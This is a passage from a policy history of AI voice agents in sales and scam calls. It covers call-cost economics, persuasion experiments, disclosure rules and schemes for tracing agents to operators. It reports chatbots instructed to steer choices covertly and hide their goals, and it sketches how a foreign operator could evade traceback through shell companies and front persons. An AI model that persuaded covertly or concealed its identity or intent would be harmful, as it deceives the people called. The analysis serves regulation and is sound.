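The Bureau of Labor Statistics puts typical pay for American telemarketers at roughly $17 an hour, or 28 cents a minute. In 2025 Retell AI, which sells voice agents, advertised prices from about 7 cents a minute, and its rival Bland AI charged about 9 cents, though prices may have changed since. At 8 cents a minute, a ten-minute conversation costs 80 cents, compared with $2.83 in wages for a typical American telemarketer, or $1.21 at the federal minimum wage of $7.25 an hour. These wage figures understate the cost of human callers, because employers also pay them for the time they wait between calls.

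Many fraudulent callers hire people in poorer countries instead of using AI. At an assumed wage of $3 an hour, ten minutes of work costs 50 cents, which is less than the AI costs.

The table puts these costs into the break-even condition, p × m > c + d, using the illustrative campaign from the first part of this history. Each call brings in an average of 2 cents, dialling costs a tenth of a cent, and the expected penalty is another tenth. One call in 200 leads to a ten-minute sales conversation. In the last row there is no recording, so the agent talks to everyone who answers. That row assumes a quarter of people pick up and stay for an average of 11 seconds, much like the people who received the Articul8 calls.

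| Who does the talking | Cost of talking, per call dialled | Gain per call dialled |
|---|---|---|
| Recording, then an American worker at $17 an hour | 1.42 cents | 0.38 cents |
| Recording, then an overseas worker at $3 an hour | 0.25 cents | 1.55 cents |
| Recording, then an AI voice agent at 8 cents a minute | 0.40 cents | 1.40 cents |
| AI voice agent throughout | 0.77 cents | 1.03 cents |

Replacing American workers with an AI more than triples the profit. This makes the campaign harder to deter, because the expected penalty needed to wipe out the profit rises from about half a cent to 1.5 cents a call. A fraudster with cheap overseas staff would save no money at these prices, but would no longer have to recruit and train them. An agent can also hold thousands of conversations at once and change languages between calls, and using one removes the risk that workers will quit or talk to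 the police.

Recorded messages are still useful because they screen out uninterested people almost for free. An agent that handled the whole call would need to make about 18% more sales to earn as much as a recording followed by an agent. If AI prices fell by half, it would need only 9% more. People might stay on the line longer for a voice that answers them, which would raise both sales and costs.

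These sums depend on the AI selling as well as a person. In the telesales test described earlier, an AI sold nearly as well as good human sellers, but the customers were scripted.

### Conversations outside the call rules

The 1991 Act's consent rules apply to calls a business makes. If a person calls a number in an advertisement, the business can have an AI voice agent answer without first asking for consent. The FTC's sales rule covers some of these incoming calls, including, since early 2025, those about technical support, but it doesn't require the agent to identify itself as an AI. The Maine, Utah and EU rules can apply no matter who placed the call.

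Website chat also falls outside the call rules, though California's bot law and the laws in Maine, Utah and the EU can apply to it. Messaging apps such as WhatsApp leave a larger gap because the FCC does not regulate them as telecommunications services. Its rules on blocking texts do not cover them, and a conversation that stays inside an app never passes through the phone companies that sign and trace calls. An operator facing stricter phone rules could therefore advertise online and persuade people in an app.

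### How many unwanted calls use AI

Nobody has a reliable count of calls that use AI voices. The FTC and FCC complaint totals do not separate AI voices from other recordings, and caller ID signatures carry no information about the voice. The Congressional Research Service reports that scammers have begun cloning the voices of people's relatives, but gives no figures.

The National Consumer Law Center's filing cites an analysis by the insurer Nationwide that found scams using generative AI had targeted about a quarter of small business owners in the previous year. That figure includes e-mail and video as well as calls, and it depends on the owners recognising AI. The filing also describes a mother in Georgia who heard what sounded like her kidnapped daughter and a man demanding $50,000. Such cases show that cloned voices can be frightening and convincing, but not how common such calls are.

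People's reports could be wrong in either direction, because a good AI voice can pass for a person and a bad phone line can make a person sound artificial. Researchers could get a better estimate by recording calls to unused numbers, like the 12,000 American ones that Infobip monitored, and testing the recordings for synthetic speech. They would still have to measure how often the test was wrong.

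## 2019 to 2026: Experiments on AI persuasion and on telling people about it

The profit estimates for AI sales calls depend on guesses that an AI voice agent closes sales about as well as a person does and that people buy less once they know an AI is calling. Researchers have tested both guesses, though mostly with typed conversations.

### From recordings to conversations

Recorded calls have done little to persuade people, at least in politics. *Do Robotic Calls from Credible Sources Influence Voter Turnout or Vote Choice?* (Shaw, Green and colleagues, 2012) tested recorded calls that cost about five cents each and found that they changed neither turnout nor vote choice. In a large experiment during the 2014 midterm elections, Kling and Stratmann found that recorded calls added only three votes for every 1,000 people called.

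A conversation can persuade people more than a fixed message. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) describes experiments in which UK adults rated a political opinion, then either read a 200-word persuasive message written by an AI or exchanged typed messages with the AI for up to ten turns. On a 100-point scale, conversations with OpenAI's GPT-4o changed opinions by 2.9 points more than its written message did, a 41% larger effect. For the later GPT-4.5, the difference was 3.6 points, or 52%. A month later, between 36% and 42% of the effect of the GPT-4o conversations remained. These results support the idea that an agent that can answer people persuades them better than a recording, although the experiments used text rather than speech.

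### AI against debaters and professional fundraisers

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with people who are unusually good at persuasion. Its four experiments included 18,978 typed conversations with 6,923 people. In the first three, participants rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, chatted with an AI or a human persuader, and rated the proposal again. A control group instead chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics.

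| Human persuaders | Number | Change in opinion compared with control | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 132 | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| Elite competitive debaters | 56 | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |
| Returning debaters, after coaching | 43 | 9.7 points | 4.1 points |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |

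The debaters included four world champions. They chose the policies that everyone argued about, spent an average of eight paid hours on research, and competed for a top prize of £1,000. For the coaching, they practised against the AI that had beaten them and saw what it would have written at any point in their own earlier conversations. The coaching raised their scores by one point, which could have been chance.

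The AI seems to have won by writing more. Its average reply was 294 words and appeared in under a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers held the AI to human speed and length, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37, and only tied with the coached debaters. Across groups, the number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did. People were also bad at noticing errors. Their sense that the other side had lied was almost unrelated to the share of its claims that were wrong.

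The fourth experiment measured donations. Hackenburg and colleagues hired 18 canvassers from AppcoUK, a firm that had spent seven years raising money for Save the Children. After a typed conversation with a canvasser or Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, people could give the charity any part of a £1 bonus. Compared with the control group, the canvassers raised the average gift by 6.6 pence and the AI raised it by 21.3 pence.

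The money was real, but giving away part of a bonus is easier than handing over bank details. The canvassers also had to type, so they could not use any skill they had with voice and manner.

Most of the effect on opinions had worn off when the researchers contacted people again five to ten months later. The AI's effect had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. Neither the AI nor the human persuaders had a detectable effect on a new donation decision after about four and a half months. This fading would matter less to a telephone seller than to a political campaign, because the seller needs the effect to last only until the customer pays.

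### Steering shoppers

People may be easier to steer when they start with no strong opinion. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) asked 2,012 regular e-book readers to choose a book from a real catalogue. They had randomly chosen a fifth of the books as "sponsored", so a person picking blindly would take a sponsored one about 20% of the time.

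On an ordinary search page that placed sponsored books near the top, 22.4% of people chose one. Only slightly more, 26.8%, did so with a chatbot that listed sponsored books first but described them neutrally. When the researchers instructed the chatbot to persuade people to take sponsored books, the figure rose to 61.2%. Fewer than a quarter of that group reported noticing any bias.

Another version of the chatbot had instructions to hide what it was doing. Even fewer people noticed, but only 40.7% chose a sponsored book. Hiding its persuasion therefore reduced the chatbot's influence by about half, measured from the 20% starting point.

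The stakes were very low. Participants could swap their chosen book for $1, and most in every group did. Someone who lets a chatbot pick a free novel might be much more careful about a $3,000 service contract.

Sellers run some of the larger commercial trials on their own products. *Selling in the Wild* (Tannenbaum, 2026) reports a trial of Javo, a text-based sales agent made by Tannenbaum's company, on 100 shopping, travel and service websites. Between May and September 2026, the trial randomly assigned 14.8 million visitors to Javo, to a general-purpose AI or, on some sites, to human chat staff, while others saw no agent. Offering Javo raised revenue per visitor by 10% compared with no agent. On the 20 sites with human chat staff, 11.26% of the visitors who chatted with Javo went on to buy, book or become a promising lead, compared with 11.20% of those who chatted with human staff. Javo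 cost 1.8% as much per conversation as human staff.

The company stands to gain from these results. The comparison with human staff is also weaker than the comparison with no agent, because it counts only visitors who chose to chat, and the two chat windows may have attracted different people. Every AI in the trial introduced itself as an AI, so the trial cannot show how disclosure affects sales. But it suggests that an AI can sell without pretending to be human, at least to people already browsing the shop.

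### What changes when the AI speaks

On the phone, an AI would lose much of the advantage that Hackenburg and colleagues measured. At a normal speaking pace of 150 words a minute, a 294-word reply takes about two minutes, and few people would listen to the end. Human sellers also talk faster than they type. The researchers' slowed-down AI is therefore a better guide to an AI voice agent than the unrestricted one. It still matched the coached debaters, who changed opinions twice as much as random members of the public did, so a voice agent would probably be a strong seller by call-centre standards.

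There is little direct evidence on spoken persuasion. In *The AI's Poker Face*, Frantzi, Hogan and colleagues (2026) asked 616 UK adults to rate, from 0 to 10, whether feminism had gone too far or not far enough. Most then talked aloud with GPT-4o for up to 12 minutes, while a control group recorded their own views. When GPT-4o was instructed to maintain that feminism had not gone far enough, it moved people about one point toward that view. When it was instructed to maintain the opposite, it moved them 0.4 points the other way.

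An AI with no assigned position and no instruction to persuade also moved people about 0.4 points towards "not far enough".

The same experiment gives a reason to distrust people's reports of how much a conversation influenced them. In most conversations the AI flattered the person or avoided really challenging them. People found those conversations more convincing and more pleasant, but their opinions changed no more than other people's.

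*A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* (2026) also found that a speaking AI persuaded people more than a control conversation did. The spoken group had only 24 people, who could read a transcript during the conversation. Participants in both experiments had agreed to take part, unlike people who answer an unexpected call.

The best evidence from real calls comes from debt collection, where AI did worse than people. Choi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *How Good is AI at Twisting Arms?*, studied a Chinese consumer lender that randomly assigned some overdue borrowers either to human callers throughout or to an AI for the first few days. By the fifth day after the due date, the AI had collected less than the human callers, and the gap equaled 12% of the overdue debt. Human callers then took over the AI's cases and closed most of the gap within weeks,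 but a small part remained a year later.

Choi and colleagues also compared the first call each borrower answered. Borrowers who got the AI were 21 percentage points less likely to promise to pay, and those who did promise were less likely to keep their word. This may be because people feel less obliged to keep a promise to a machine.

The lender's AI followed a script, sorted borrowers' replies into seven types, and had a voice that was easy to recognise as artificial. Current agents are far more capable, so the 12% figure is probably out of date. Borrowers might still make weaker promises to a better agent if they knew it was a machine.

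Operators can also adjust a chatbot's voice in ways that would be impractical with human staff. Jia, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *The AI Voice Assortment Problem*, compared tones and phrasings in five field experiments with 123,946 chatbot calls. Gentle and stern tones worked better than a flirtatious one, and statements worked better than questions. No single voice was best for everybody. The results varied with the customer's gender, the price of the product and the day of the week, and an operator could change the voice from call to call to match.

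Other recent trials with AI voices had different aims. *AI Telephone Surveying* (2025) tested an AI interviewer on members of an American survey panel. Jabarian and Henkel (2026), in *Voice AI in Firms*, studied job interviews, where applicants had a good reason to keep talking. Offer-Westort, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Deep canvassing with automated conversational agents*, tested an AI canvasser, but on social media. Randomised trials in which an AI voice phones voters or donors are hard to find, although a political group has already asked the FCC to allow such calls to mobile phones without consent.

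### Announcing that the caller is an AI

The largest reported effect of identity disclosure comes from *Frontiers: Machines vs. Humans* (Luo, Tong and colleagues, 2019), in which chatbots and human staff called more than 6,200 customers of a financial services company to offer loan renewals. Chatbots that did not identify themselves sold as well as proficient staff and four times as well as inexperienced staff. When a chatbot said it was a chatbot at the start of the call, purchases fell by more than 79.7%.

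Customers who heard the announcement were curt and rated the chatbot as less knowledgeable and less empathetic, although its abilities were the same. According to INFORMS's *Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Sales by Four Times* (2019), a press release from the journal's publisher, other customers learned about the chatbot after the conversation or only after they had bought something. Late disclosure reduced sales less, as one would expect when customers have already heard the whole pitch.

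A more recent experiment on real calls found a much smaller effect. For *Identity Disclosure and Anthropomorphism in Voice Chatbot Design*, Xu, Dai and Yan (2026) worked with a Chinese freight platform whose voice chatbot called 11,000 truck drivers. Telling drivers at the start of the call that they were speaking to a chatbot made them about 11% less likely to respond.

Xu and colleagues also gave the chatbot interjections and filler words, such as "oh" and "um". Drivers then talked for about 25% longer and were about 10% more likely to say they would accept an order. The fillers helped even when the chatbot had identified itself. An operator could therefore obey an identity rule and still win back some of the lost business by making the chatbot sound more human.

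In typed conversations, telling people they are talking to an AI has made almost no difference to how much it persuades them. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, had 1,500 UK adults chat with an AI that argued for a policy. Without a label, the AI raised support by 12.6 points on a 100-point scale. With a prominent "AI-generated" label before and during the chat, it raised support by 13.1 points. The experiment was large enough to rule out the label having an effect of more than 3.7 points in either direction.

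Earlier studies had similar findings. According to Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, Gallegos and colleagues (2026) found that labelling written messages as AI-generated did not make them less persuasive. Boissin and colleagues (2025) found that conversations meant to reduce belief in conspiracy theories worked about equally well whether people thought they were talking to an AI or to a person.

### Why the results differ

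| Experiment | How people took part | Effect of saying it was an AI | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loan sales calls, published 2019 | By phone, free to hang up | Purchases fell by more than 79.7% | How people react to today's AI voices |
| Freight calls, published 2026 | By phone, free to hang up | Responses fell by about 11% | How strangers react to a cold call, since the drivers were on the platform |
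| Policy chats, July 2026 | By typing, for at least two paid rounds | No meaningful change in attitudes | Who would have refused to talk, or what they would have bought |

Phone customers could hang up, whereas the paid participants had to stay for two rounds, but this probably explains only part of the difference. Luo and colleagues found that their result held when they accounted for hang-ups. In the Chinese debt study, borrowers were no more likely to hang up on the AI within ten seconds, but their conversations with it were 31 seconds shorter. People seem to stay on the line for a while but give the machine less attention.

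People's prior knowledge probably matters more. In the policy chats, 98% to 99% of participants correctly said afterwards that they had talked to an AI, whether or not they had seen a label, so the label gave them no new information. Nearly 30% of the unlabelled group even misremembered seeing one. On the loan calls, the unannounced chatbots sold so well that many customers had presumably taken them for people, so the announcement did give customers new information.

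In the conspiracy conversations, however, believing that the AI was human made little difference. This may be because the outcome was different. Someone can judge an argument about a conspiracy theory on its merits, but a person accepting a loan by phone also has to trust whoever is arranging it, and may not want to buy from an AI even if its arguments are convincing.

The 79.7% figure is also probably too high for today. Luo and colleagues found that customers with previous experience of AI reacted less strongly to the announcement, and far more people have that experience now. On the other hand, today's voices are harder to recognise as artificial, so an announcement may surprise more listeners. Only repeating the experiment with a current AI voice agent could show the net effect of these changes.

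### Revealing what the AI is trying to do

Rauchfleisch and Jungherr tested intent disclosure on a third group in the policy chats. These participants saw the AI label and a warning that the chatbot had instructions to change their opinion. They were also told which position it would argue for and shown an excerpt from its instructions, including the order not to reveal its goal. Support for the policy rose by only 6.3 points in this group, about half as much as in the other two.

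People who saw the instructions argued back more in their heads and rated the conversation as more manipulative. They were not significantly angrier. They wrote slightly more messages than the unlabelled group, so the smaller effect did not come from people leaving early. They also wanted tougher penalties for the campaign behind the chatbot, which gives operators a reason to avoid this kind of disclosure unless the law requires it.

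The result applies to both disclosures together, so nobody knows how much of the drop came from learning the chatbot's goal and how much from learning that it had orders to hide that goal. All three groups had also been told that the chatbot came from a campaign promoting the policy, so just knowing that it had a side was evidently not enough to produce the same resistance.

The shopping experiment gives reason not to expect too much from disclosure. Salvi and colleagues told one group in advance that the chatbot would promote some products, and marked those products "Sponsored". In that group, 55.5% chose a sponsored book, compared with 61.2% without the warning. The difference could be due to chance, but the data would also fit a real reduction of up to about 12 points.

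Participants don't seem to have absorbed the warning. When the researchers later explained the experiment and identified the sponsored books, about 5% of the warned group changed their minds about keeping their book, roughly the same share as among those who weren't warned.

Several differences might explain why intent disclosure worked in one experiment and barely worked in the other. The shoppers had come for help with a choice, and a sponsored book could suit them well. Their warning was general, while people in the policy chats read the chatbot's actual instructions. Shoppers have also seen "Sponsored" on so many websites that they may no longer notice it. If familiarity is the problem, people could also stop noticing a standard announcement on every AI sales call.

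### What a disclosure rule would have to say

A phone agent cannot show anyone a page of instructions. The passage quoted in the policy chats was about 80 words and would take half a minute to read aloud, and a real sales agent's instructions can run to many pages. A rule for calls would need something closer to one sentence, such as "I'm an AI calling for Acme Warranties, and my job is to sell you a service contract today." None of these experiments tested a spoken sentence like that, so its effect is unknown.

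The rule's definition of the goal would also matter. If it covered only the written instructions, an operator could train the model to persuade and leave that goal out of the instructions. Tannenbaum describes part of how this works in Javo, whose developers trained it to prefer replies that had come before a purchase, a booking or a lead in past conversations. An AI can also push people in a direction that nobody wrote down, as in Frantzi and colleagues' experiment. A better test would be what the operator wants from the call and is paid for.

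The loan calls show why rules have to set the timing of disclosure. A seller who can choose when to disclose will do it late, when it loses the fewest sales, and some current laws allow this. The announcement should come before the pitch. It would make sense to repeat the goal just before the person agrees to pay, because a spoken sentence lasts only seconds, while the labels in the policy chats stayed on screen throughout.

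Checking identity disclosure would be fairly easy. Regulators could place test calls to sellers, or require operators to keep recordings so that inspectors could listen to the first few seconds of a sample. Checking intent disclosure would take more work, because an inspector would have to compare what the agent said with its instructions, its training and the operator's contracts. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr argue that such disclosures should be binding and open to audit, since they otherwise depend on what the operator chooses to report.

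Regulators have relied heavily on complaints to find illegal robocalls, but complaints would be a poor substitute for these checks because a person has to notice a problem before reporting it. Most of the shoppers did not notice that the chatbot was steering them, and the people in the debate experiments could not tell which claims were false.

Disclosure's effect on profits depends on which experiment best predicts the loss of sales. In the illustrative campaign where a recording passes interested listeners to an AI, each call brings in 2 cents and costs 0.6 cents, including the expected penalty. That campaign would lose money only if disclosure prevented more than 70% of sales. A reduction as large as the one in the loan calls would be enough, but an 11% reduction, or even a halving, would not.

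For an honest seller that is not a failure, because disclosure is meant to let people decide with the facts, and a useful product should survive it. But if disclosure halved sales, a seller who kept quiet would earn a cent more per call than a competitor who obeyed the rule. A 1 in 100,000 chance of paying a $1,000 penalty on each call would cancel that advantage. A solvent company that people can sue might well face that risk, but a shell company abroad would not.

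Fraudsters posing as a bank or a grandchild would ignore the rule. It could even help them a little, because if every lawful AI agent announced itself, people might start to assume that a voice that didn't was human.

A disclosure rule would at least make some cases easier to prove. An investigator would not have to show that the agent lied or that anyone lost money. Most of the evidence would be a recording in which the AI never identified itself, much as most of the evidence in a Do Not Call case is the dates of the call and the registration. The investigator would still have to prove that the voice was artificial and find out who was using it.

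## 2025 to 2026: Tracing AI agents to the people behind them

A recording can prove that an AI agent never identified itself, but it doesn't show who deployed it. Caller ID signatures identify the displayed number and the phone company that signed the call, but not the seller, the operator or the software. A traceback can also identify the phone company's customer, but that customer might be a firm that rents AI voice agents to hundreds of businesses.

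### Who can see what

Suppose Acme Warranties hires a marketing firm to sell its service contracts by phone. The marketing firm is the operator. It builds its agent on a voice platform, a company that rents out speech recognition, synthetic voices and the software that connects them to a phone line. The platform sends the transcribed words to a language model run by another company. A phone company carries the calls, and a payment firm handles customers' card payments.

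| Business | What it can see | What it may not see |
|---|---|---|
| Seller | Its contract with the operator, and every sale | How the agent made the sale |
| Operator | The agent's instructions, the call list and the recordings | Very little, but it has the most reason to hide what it knows |
| Voice platform | The operator's account, the instructions and the conversations | Whether the people called had consented |
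| Model developer | The text of the conversations, if it runs the model itself | Anything at all, if the operator runs its own copy |
| Originating phone company | Its customer's account, the numbers called and the length of each call | What the agent said, or whether it was an AI |
| Payment firm | The seller's bank account and any disputed payments | Which call led to which sale |

A law could require any of these businesses to keep records, and most of them could refuse service. The voice platform could keep the most useful records for checking whether an agent disclosed its intent, because it can store both the agent's instructions and what the agent said.

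The seller is often the easiest to find because it wants to be paid. An investigator who buys one of Acme's contracts can see from the card statement who took the money, without tracing the call. This doesn't work when a fraudster asks for gift cards.

### Identifiers for agents

*IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) proposes giving each running copy of an AI system its own identifier, like an aircraft's tail number. Part of the identifier would show which system it was, and the rest would identify the session. It would link to the system's documentation, a list of past incidents, and the identifiers of any agents that had created that copy or been created by it.

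Chan and colleagues give the example of a phone scam in which a user tells an agent to make fraudulent calls, and the agent creates helper agents, possibly through several AI companies. The phone company stores each helper's identifier with its usual record of the call. When victims complain, the police follow the identifiers back to the first agent and ask the company running it for the user's details. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that the police could also trace internet addresses, so the identifiers might only save time in this case.

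*Infrastructure for AI Agents*, a later paper by Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025), adds "identity binding", which ties an agent to a legally responsible person or company. An agent's VoIP calls, for example, could carry a tag identifying whoever controls the agent. A trusted intermediary could hold the name and release it only for a legitimate reason, such as a lawsuit, so the person answering would not need to see it.

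Some governments are moving toward making AI agents traceable to the people behind them. Singapore's framework for AI agents treats identity as a basic safeguard, and a 2026 Chinese guide calls for a central register of agents and their developers, according to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026).

### Proof that someone authorised the agent

An identifier doesn't show what an agent has permission to do. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) proposes adding that information to the systems that already let people log in to one website with an account from another.

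The user logs in to an identity provider, the company that holds the account, and registers the agent there. The user then signs a delegation token, a digital document that refers to both the user and the agent. The token states what the agent may do, and when the permission expires or how to check whether the user has cancelled it. A website can then confirm that it is dealing with an AI, that a particular person sent the AI, and that the AI may, for example, spend up to $400 on a flight.

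The token could also include a summary of the agent's goal. For Acme's agent, that might be "sell service contracts until December 31", which an inspector could compare with what the agent told customers. But the operator would write the summary and could leave out anything embarrassing. The design is also intended mainly for agents that deal with websites and other software. Caller ID signatures have no standard field for a delegation token, so phone companies would have to agree on one.

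### Signed requests on the web

AI agents that browse the web can already sign their requests. The draft *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (Meunier and Major, 2026) describes the method, known as Web Bot Auth. The agent adds a digital signature to its page request, along with a web address where its owner publishes the matching public key. The website fetches the key, checks the signature and keeps the key for later visits. According to *terms.txt* (Chowdhury, 2026), a working group of the Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes internet standards, adopted the draft on September 1, 2026.

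A valid signature proves that the sender holds a key published at that address. It does not identify the operator or show that the agent is honest, and an operator with a bad reputation can switch to a new address. Meunier and Major accept these limits because they designed the system for honest agents that want websites to recognise them. *Proof-of-Agentness* (2026) points out that a signature also doesn't prove that an AI sent the request, since an ordinary script can use the same identity.

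*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026) examined 30 agents and found that only OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent signed its requests. Six presented themselves to websites as something like an ordinary Chrome browser, and 21 had no documented practice of telling people by default that they were AI.

### Verified names on the phone

The FCC's proposal of October 2025 would help the person answering a call more directly. Some phones show a tick when a call has an A grade, and the agency worries that people take this to mean the call is honest. The proposal (Federal Register, 2025) would require a phone company that sends the tick to a customer's phone to send the caller's verified name too, though the company could avoid this by not sending the tick.

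The originating provider would have to take reasonable steps to check the name. It could then use a standard called Rich Call Data to add the name to the signed record that already carries the phone number. The record can also hold links to a logo and a website. As with the number, the signature would reveal any change to the name. The plan was still a proposal in May 2026.

Most people seem to want to know who is calling. In one survey the FCC cites, 78% had missed an important call in the previous month because they hadn't answered an unidentified caller. In another, 73% said they would answer if they could see a name. Adding a logo and the reason for the call raised this only to 78%. But these figures are about whether people answer, and a fraudster with a respectable company name would also benefit from more people answering.

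### Checks by voice platforms

A voice platform could ask new customers for company documents, refuse to clone a voice without its owner's permission, and close the accounts of operators who break the rules. The platform would have to act quickly, because the fake Biden recordings took at most 76 minutes to make.

The FCC's existing know-your-customer rule applies to originating providers, so it doesn't cover a platform that leaves phone service to someone else. A platform that resells phone service along with its agents might count as an "initiating provider" under the May 2026 proposal, and would then have to choose the grade for its customers' calls. If neither applies, a platform's checks on its customers may be largely voluntary, and a strict platform risks losing customers to a lax one.

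### Four questions from the phone record

The history of caller ID signing suggests asking who vouches for an AI agent, who pays the party that vouches, who can withdraw the agent's credential, and what happens to traffic without a credential.

| Scheme | Who vouches | Who pays them | Who can withdraw it | Traffic without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent identifier | The company running the agent | The operator | That company | Each service decides |
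| Delegation token | The identity provider for the user, and the user for the agent | Depends on the provider | The user | Each service decides |
| Signed web request | The owner of the web address | Nobody | The owner, by removing the key | Each website decides |
| Verified caller name | The originating provider | The caller | The provider; STI-GA can also revoke the provider's right to sign | The call goes through without a verified name |
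| Voice platform's checks | The platform | The operator | The platform, by closing the account | The operator uses another platform or its own software |

Agent identifiers, verified names and platform checks all rely on a company to judge its own paying customers. Many bad calls got good grades because phone companies graded their own customers' calls. Chan and colleagues describe a similar failure on the web, where TRUSTe certified websites' privacy policies but often did not check them. A seal is most useful to a site that people would otherwise distrust. They cite a 2009 study by Edelman, which found that websites with TRUSTe's seal were significantly less trustworthy than those without.

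Signed web requests avoid this conflict because owners vouch only for themselves, but a signature then provides little information about them. A user can cancel a delegation token if the agent misbehaves, but that doesn't protect the public when the user is the one breaking the law.

Withdrawing a credential can also be slow. Web Bot Auth has no way to announce that someone has stolen a key. The owner can only remove the key from the published list, and websites may keep accepting it until they next refresh their copies, which could take a day under the sample settings.

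Most of these schemes let each service decide how to treat agents without a credential. Meunier and Major argue that services can't infer anything about a sender from a missing signature, which is reasonable while most web traffic is unsigned. Chan and colleagues also recommend letting agents without identifiers use services for now. But if services accept these agents, a dishonest operator loses little by not identifying its own. The Robocall Mitigation Database is stricter, because phone companies must refuse calls from any provider that isn't listed.

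### An agent run from abroad

Suppose an operator in another country wants to sell worthless debt-reduction plans to Americans. The operator downloads an open-weight model, which anyone can run on their own computers, and adds free voice software. It registers a shell company in Wyoming, opens an account with a small American VoIP carrier and rents local numbers.

The model's developer never sees the conversations, and no voice platform is involved. The phone network doesn't require an agent identifier. If the carrier started requiring one, the operator could claim its callers were human, and the carrier's records would not show otherwise.

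The calls would correctly receive an A grade, because the carrier itself assigned the numbers. Under the FCC's plan, people might see the shell company's name marked as verified, since the company exists and the name is accurate. The plan would also require phone companies to tell people when a call comes from abroad, but the operator could run the agent on a rented server in Virginia and argue that the calls start there.

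The operator cannot avoid the carrier's customer checks. But even under the April 2026 proposal, a paid front person could supply the address and identification number, much as the car-warranty group used friends and assistants. A traceback would then lead to the carrier and the front person, and might stop there.

The operator would also make money while the investigators worked. Suppose it makes a million calls a day, and each of the four companies in the call path takes the full 24 hours to answer a traceback request. At the earlier estimate of 1.03 cents in profit per call for an AI voice agent that handles the whole conversation, the operator would make about $41,000 before the traceback was complete.

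The carrier could prevent much of this by limiting new customers to a few hundred calls a day until it had checked them thoroughly. It would not need to know whether an AI was talking. If the victims paid by card, the payment firm could also hold back the money when the victims began to dispute the charges.

### One opt-out for calls, texts and chat

The November 2026 opt-out rules don't cover messaging apps, so a person who tells an AI voice agent to stop calling may next hear from the same operator in one of those apps. The FCC is asking how opt-outs should apply to a caller's affiliates, with final comments due on December 28, according to *FCC Revises TCPA Rules for Informational Calls, Seeks Comment on Further Changes*.

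A broader rule, probably from Congress, could make one opt-out request cover every channel. To comply, an operator would have to know that a phone number and a chat account belong to the same person, so the rule could encourage more tracking. To avoid that, the rule should apply across channels only where the operator already links the two for marketing and can therefore already recognise the person.

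The rule should also bind the seller. Otherwise Acme could hire a new marketing firm to contact everyone who had told the old one to stop.

The closest evidence on how well this might work is that people recalled getting far fewer sales calls after joining the Do Not Call Registry. But one registration covers most sellers, so an opt-out that bound only a single operator or seller would achieve less, especially for someone whose details a lead generator had sold to thousands of companies. Software on the person's phone could send all the requests automatically if it could identify the companies.

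### Letting the phone answer first

Recent Google and Apple phones can answer an unknown call with an automated voice that asks who is calling and why, then show the owner the reply. This could make calls by AI voice agents much less profitable. In the illustrative campaign where an agent handles the whole call, the caller has 1.4 cents left per call after paying for dialling, penalties and sales conversations. That covers about ten seconds of the agent's time at 8 cents a minute. If screening software kept the agent on the line for longer than that on every call, the campaign would lose money.

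The caller could respond by playing a cheap recording to the screening software and bringing in the agent only when a person picked up. At a cent a minute, half a minute with the screening software would cost half a cent. The caller could also use the recording to lie about who was calling.

An assistant that could check credentials would be harder to fool. Chan and colleagues suggest that personal AI assistants could reject agents without a suitable identifier, much as web browsers warn people about insecure websites. Secure web connections became normal without a central enforcer, partly because browsers and search engines pushed for them. Phone makers could put similar pressure on callers, but if they moved too early, their assistants would reject calls from schools and clinics with old phone systems.

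When a person already knows the caller, their two phones can check each other. *CALLSHIELD* (Rabhi, Boshmaf and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that hides a coded exchange in the sound of the call. Both phones need a secret key that their owners shared in advance. In tests, the system recognised the right caller more than 99% of the time on clear audio and more than 95% with common distortions, and it never accepted a caller without the key.

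The check takes 63 seconds on average, which is a long time to keep talking to a possible fraudster. Still, it could expose a caller using a cloned voice to pose as someone's daughter before the parent sent any money. It could not help with a first call from an unfamiliar seller, because the seller and the person called would have no shared key.

### Anonymity, personal data and power

Tracing can expose people who have good reasons to stay anonymous. Chan and colleagues warn that it could discourage whistleblowers and put people at risk of harassment. American law gives anonymous political speech some protection. In *McIntyre v. Ohio Elections Commission* (1995), the Supreme Court struck down a state ban on anonymous campaign leaflets.

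A rule could meet much of this objection by having phone companies keep the operator's name on file and release it only under a court order. It could also exempt anyone who makes only a few calls. A volunteer using an AI voice to call 50 neighbours is closer to the leafleter in *McIntyre* than a campaign making a million calls is. Callers who use recorded messages, including political callers, already have to identify themselves. Verified names need more care because the person called sees them. The FCC has asked how to treat domestic violence shelters and people who choose to hide their caller ID, and under the industry standard, phone companies are already supposed to hide the name when a caller asks for privacy.

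Stored names also attract hackers. One response is to divide the information. *Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents* (He, Shan and colleagues, 2026) describes a national system in which China plans to do this. The Ministry of Public Security would know who a person was but not which agents they ran. The State Information Center would know which agents belonged to the same pseudonym but not who was behind it. Businesses dealing with an agent would see neither the person's identity nor which other agents shared its pseudonym.

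He and his colleagues, some of whom work for organisations involved in the system, acknowledge its limits. A government that can compel both agencies can identify anyone, and encryption does not prevent this. The system can also identify a "straw principal", a real person who is not the one responsible, like the front person in the debt-reduction example. Their paper came out before the system's planned launch in the third quarter of 2026, so it has no results from actual use.

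In the United States, phone companies could hold customers' names while voice platforms held the agents' records, with only a reference number connecting them. A hacker who broke into one company would then get either the names or the records, but not both.

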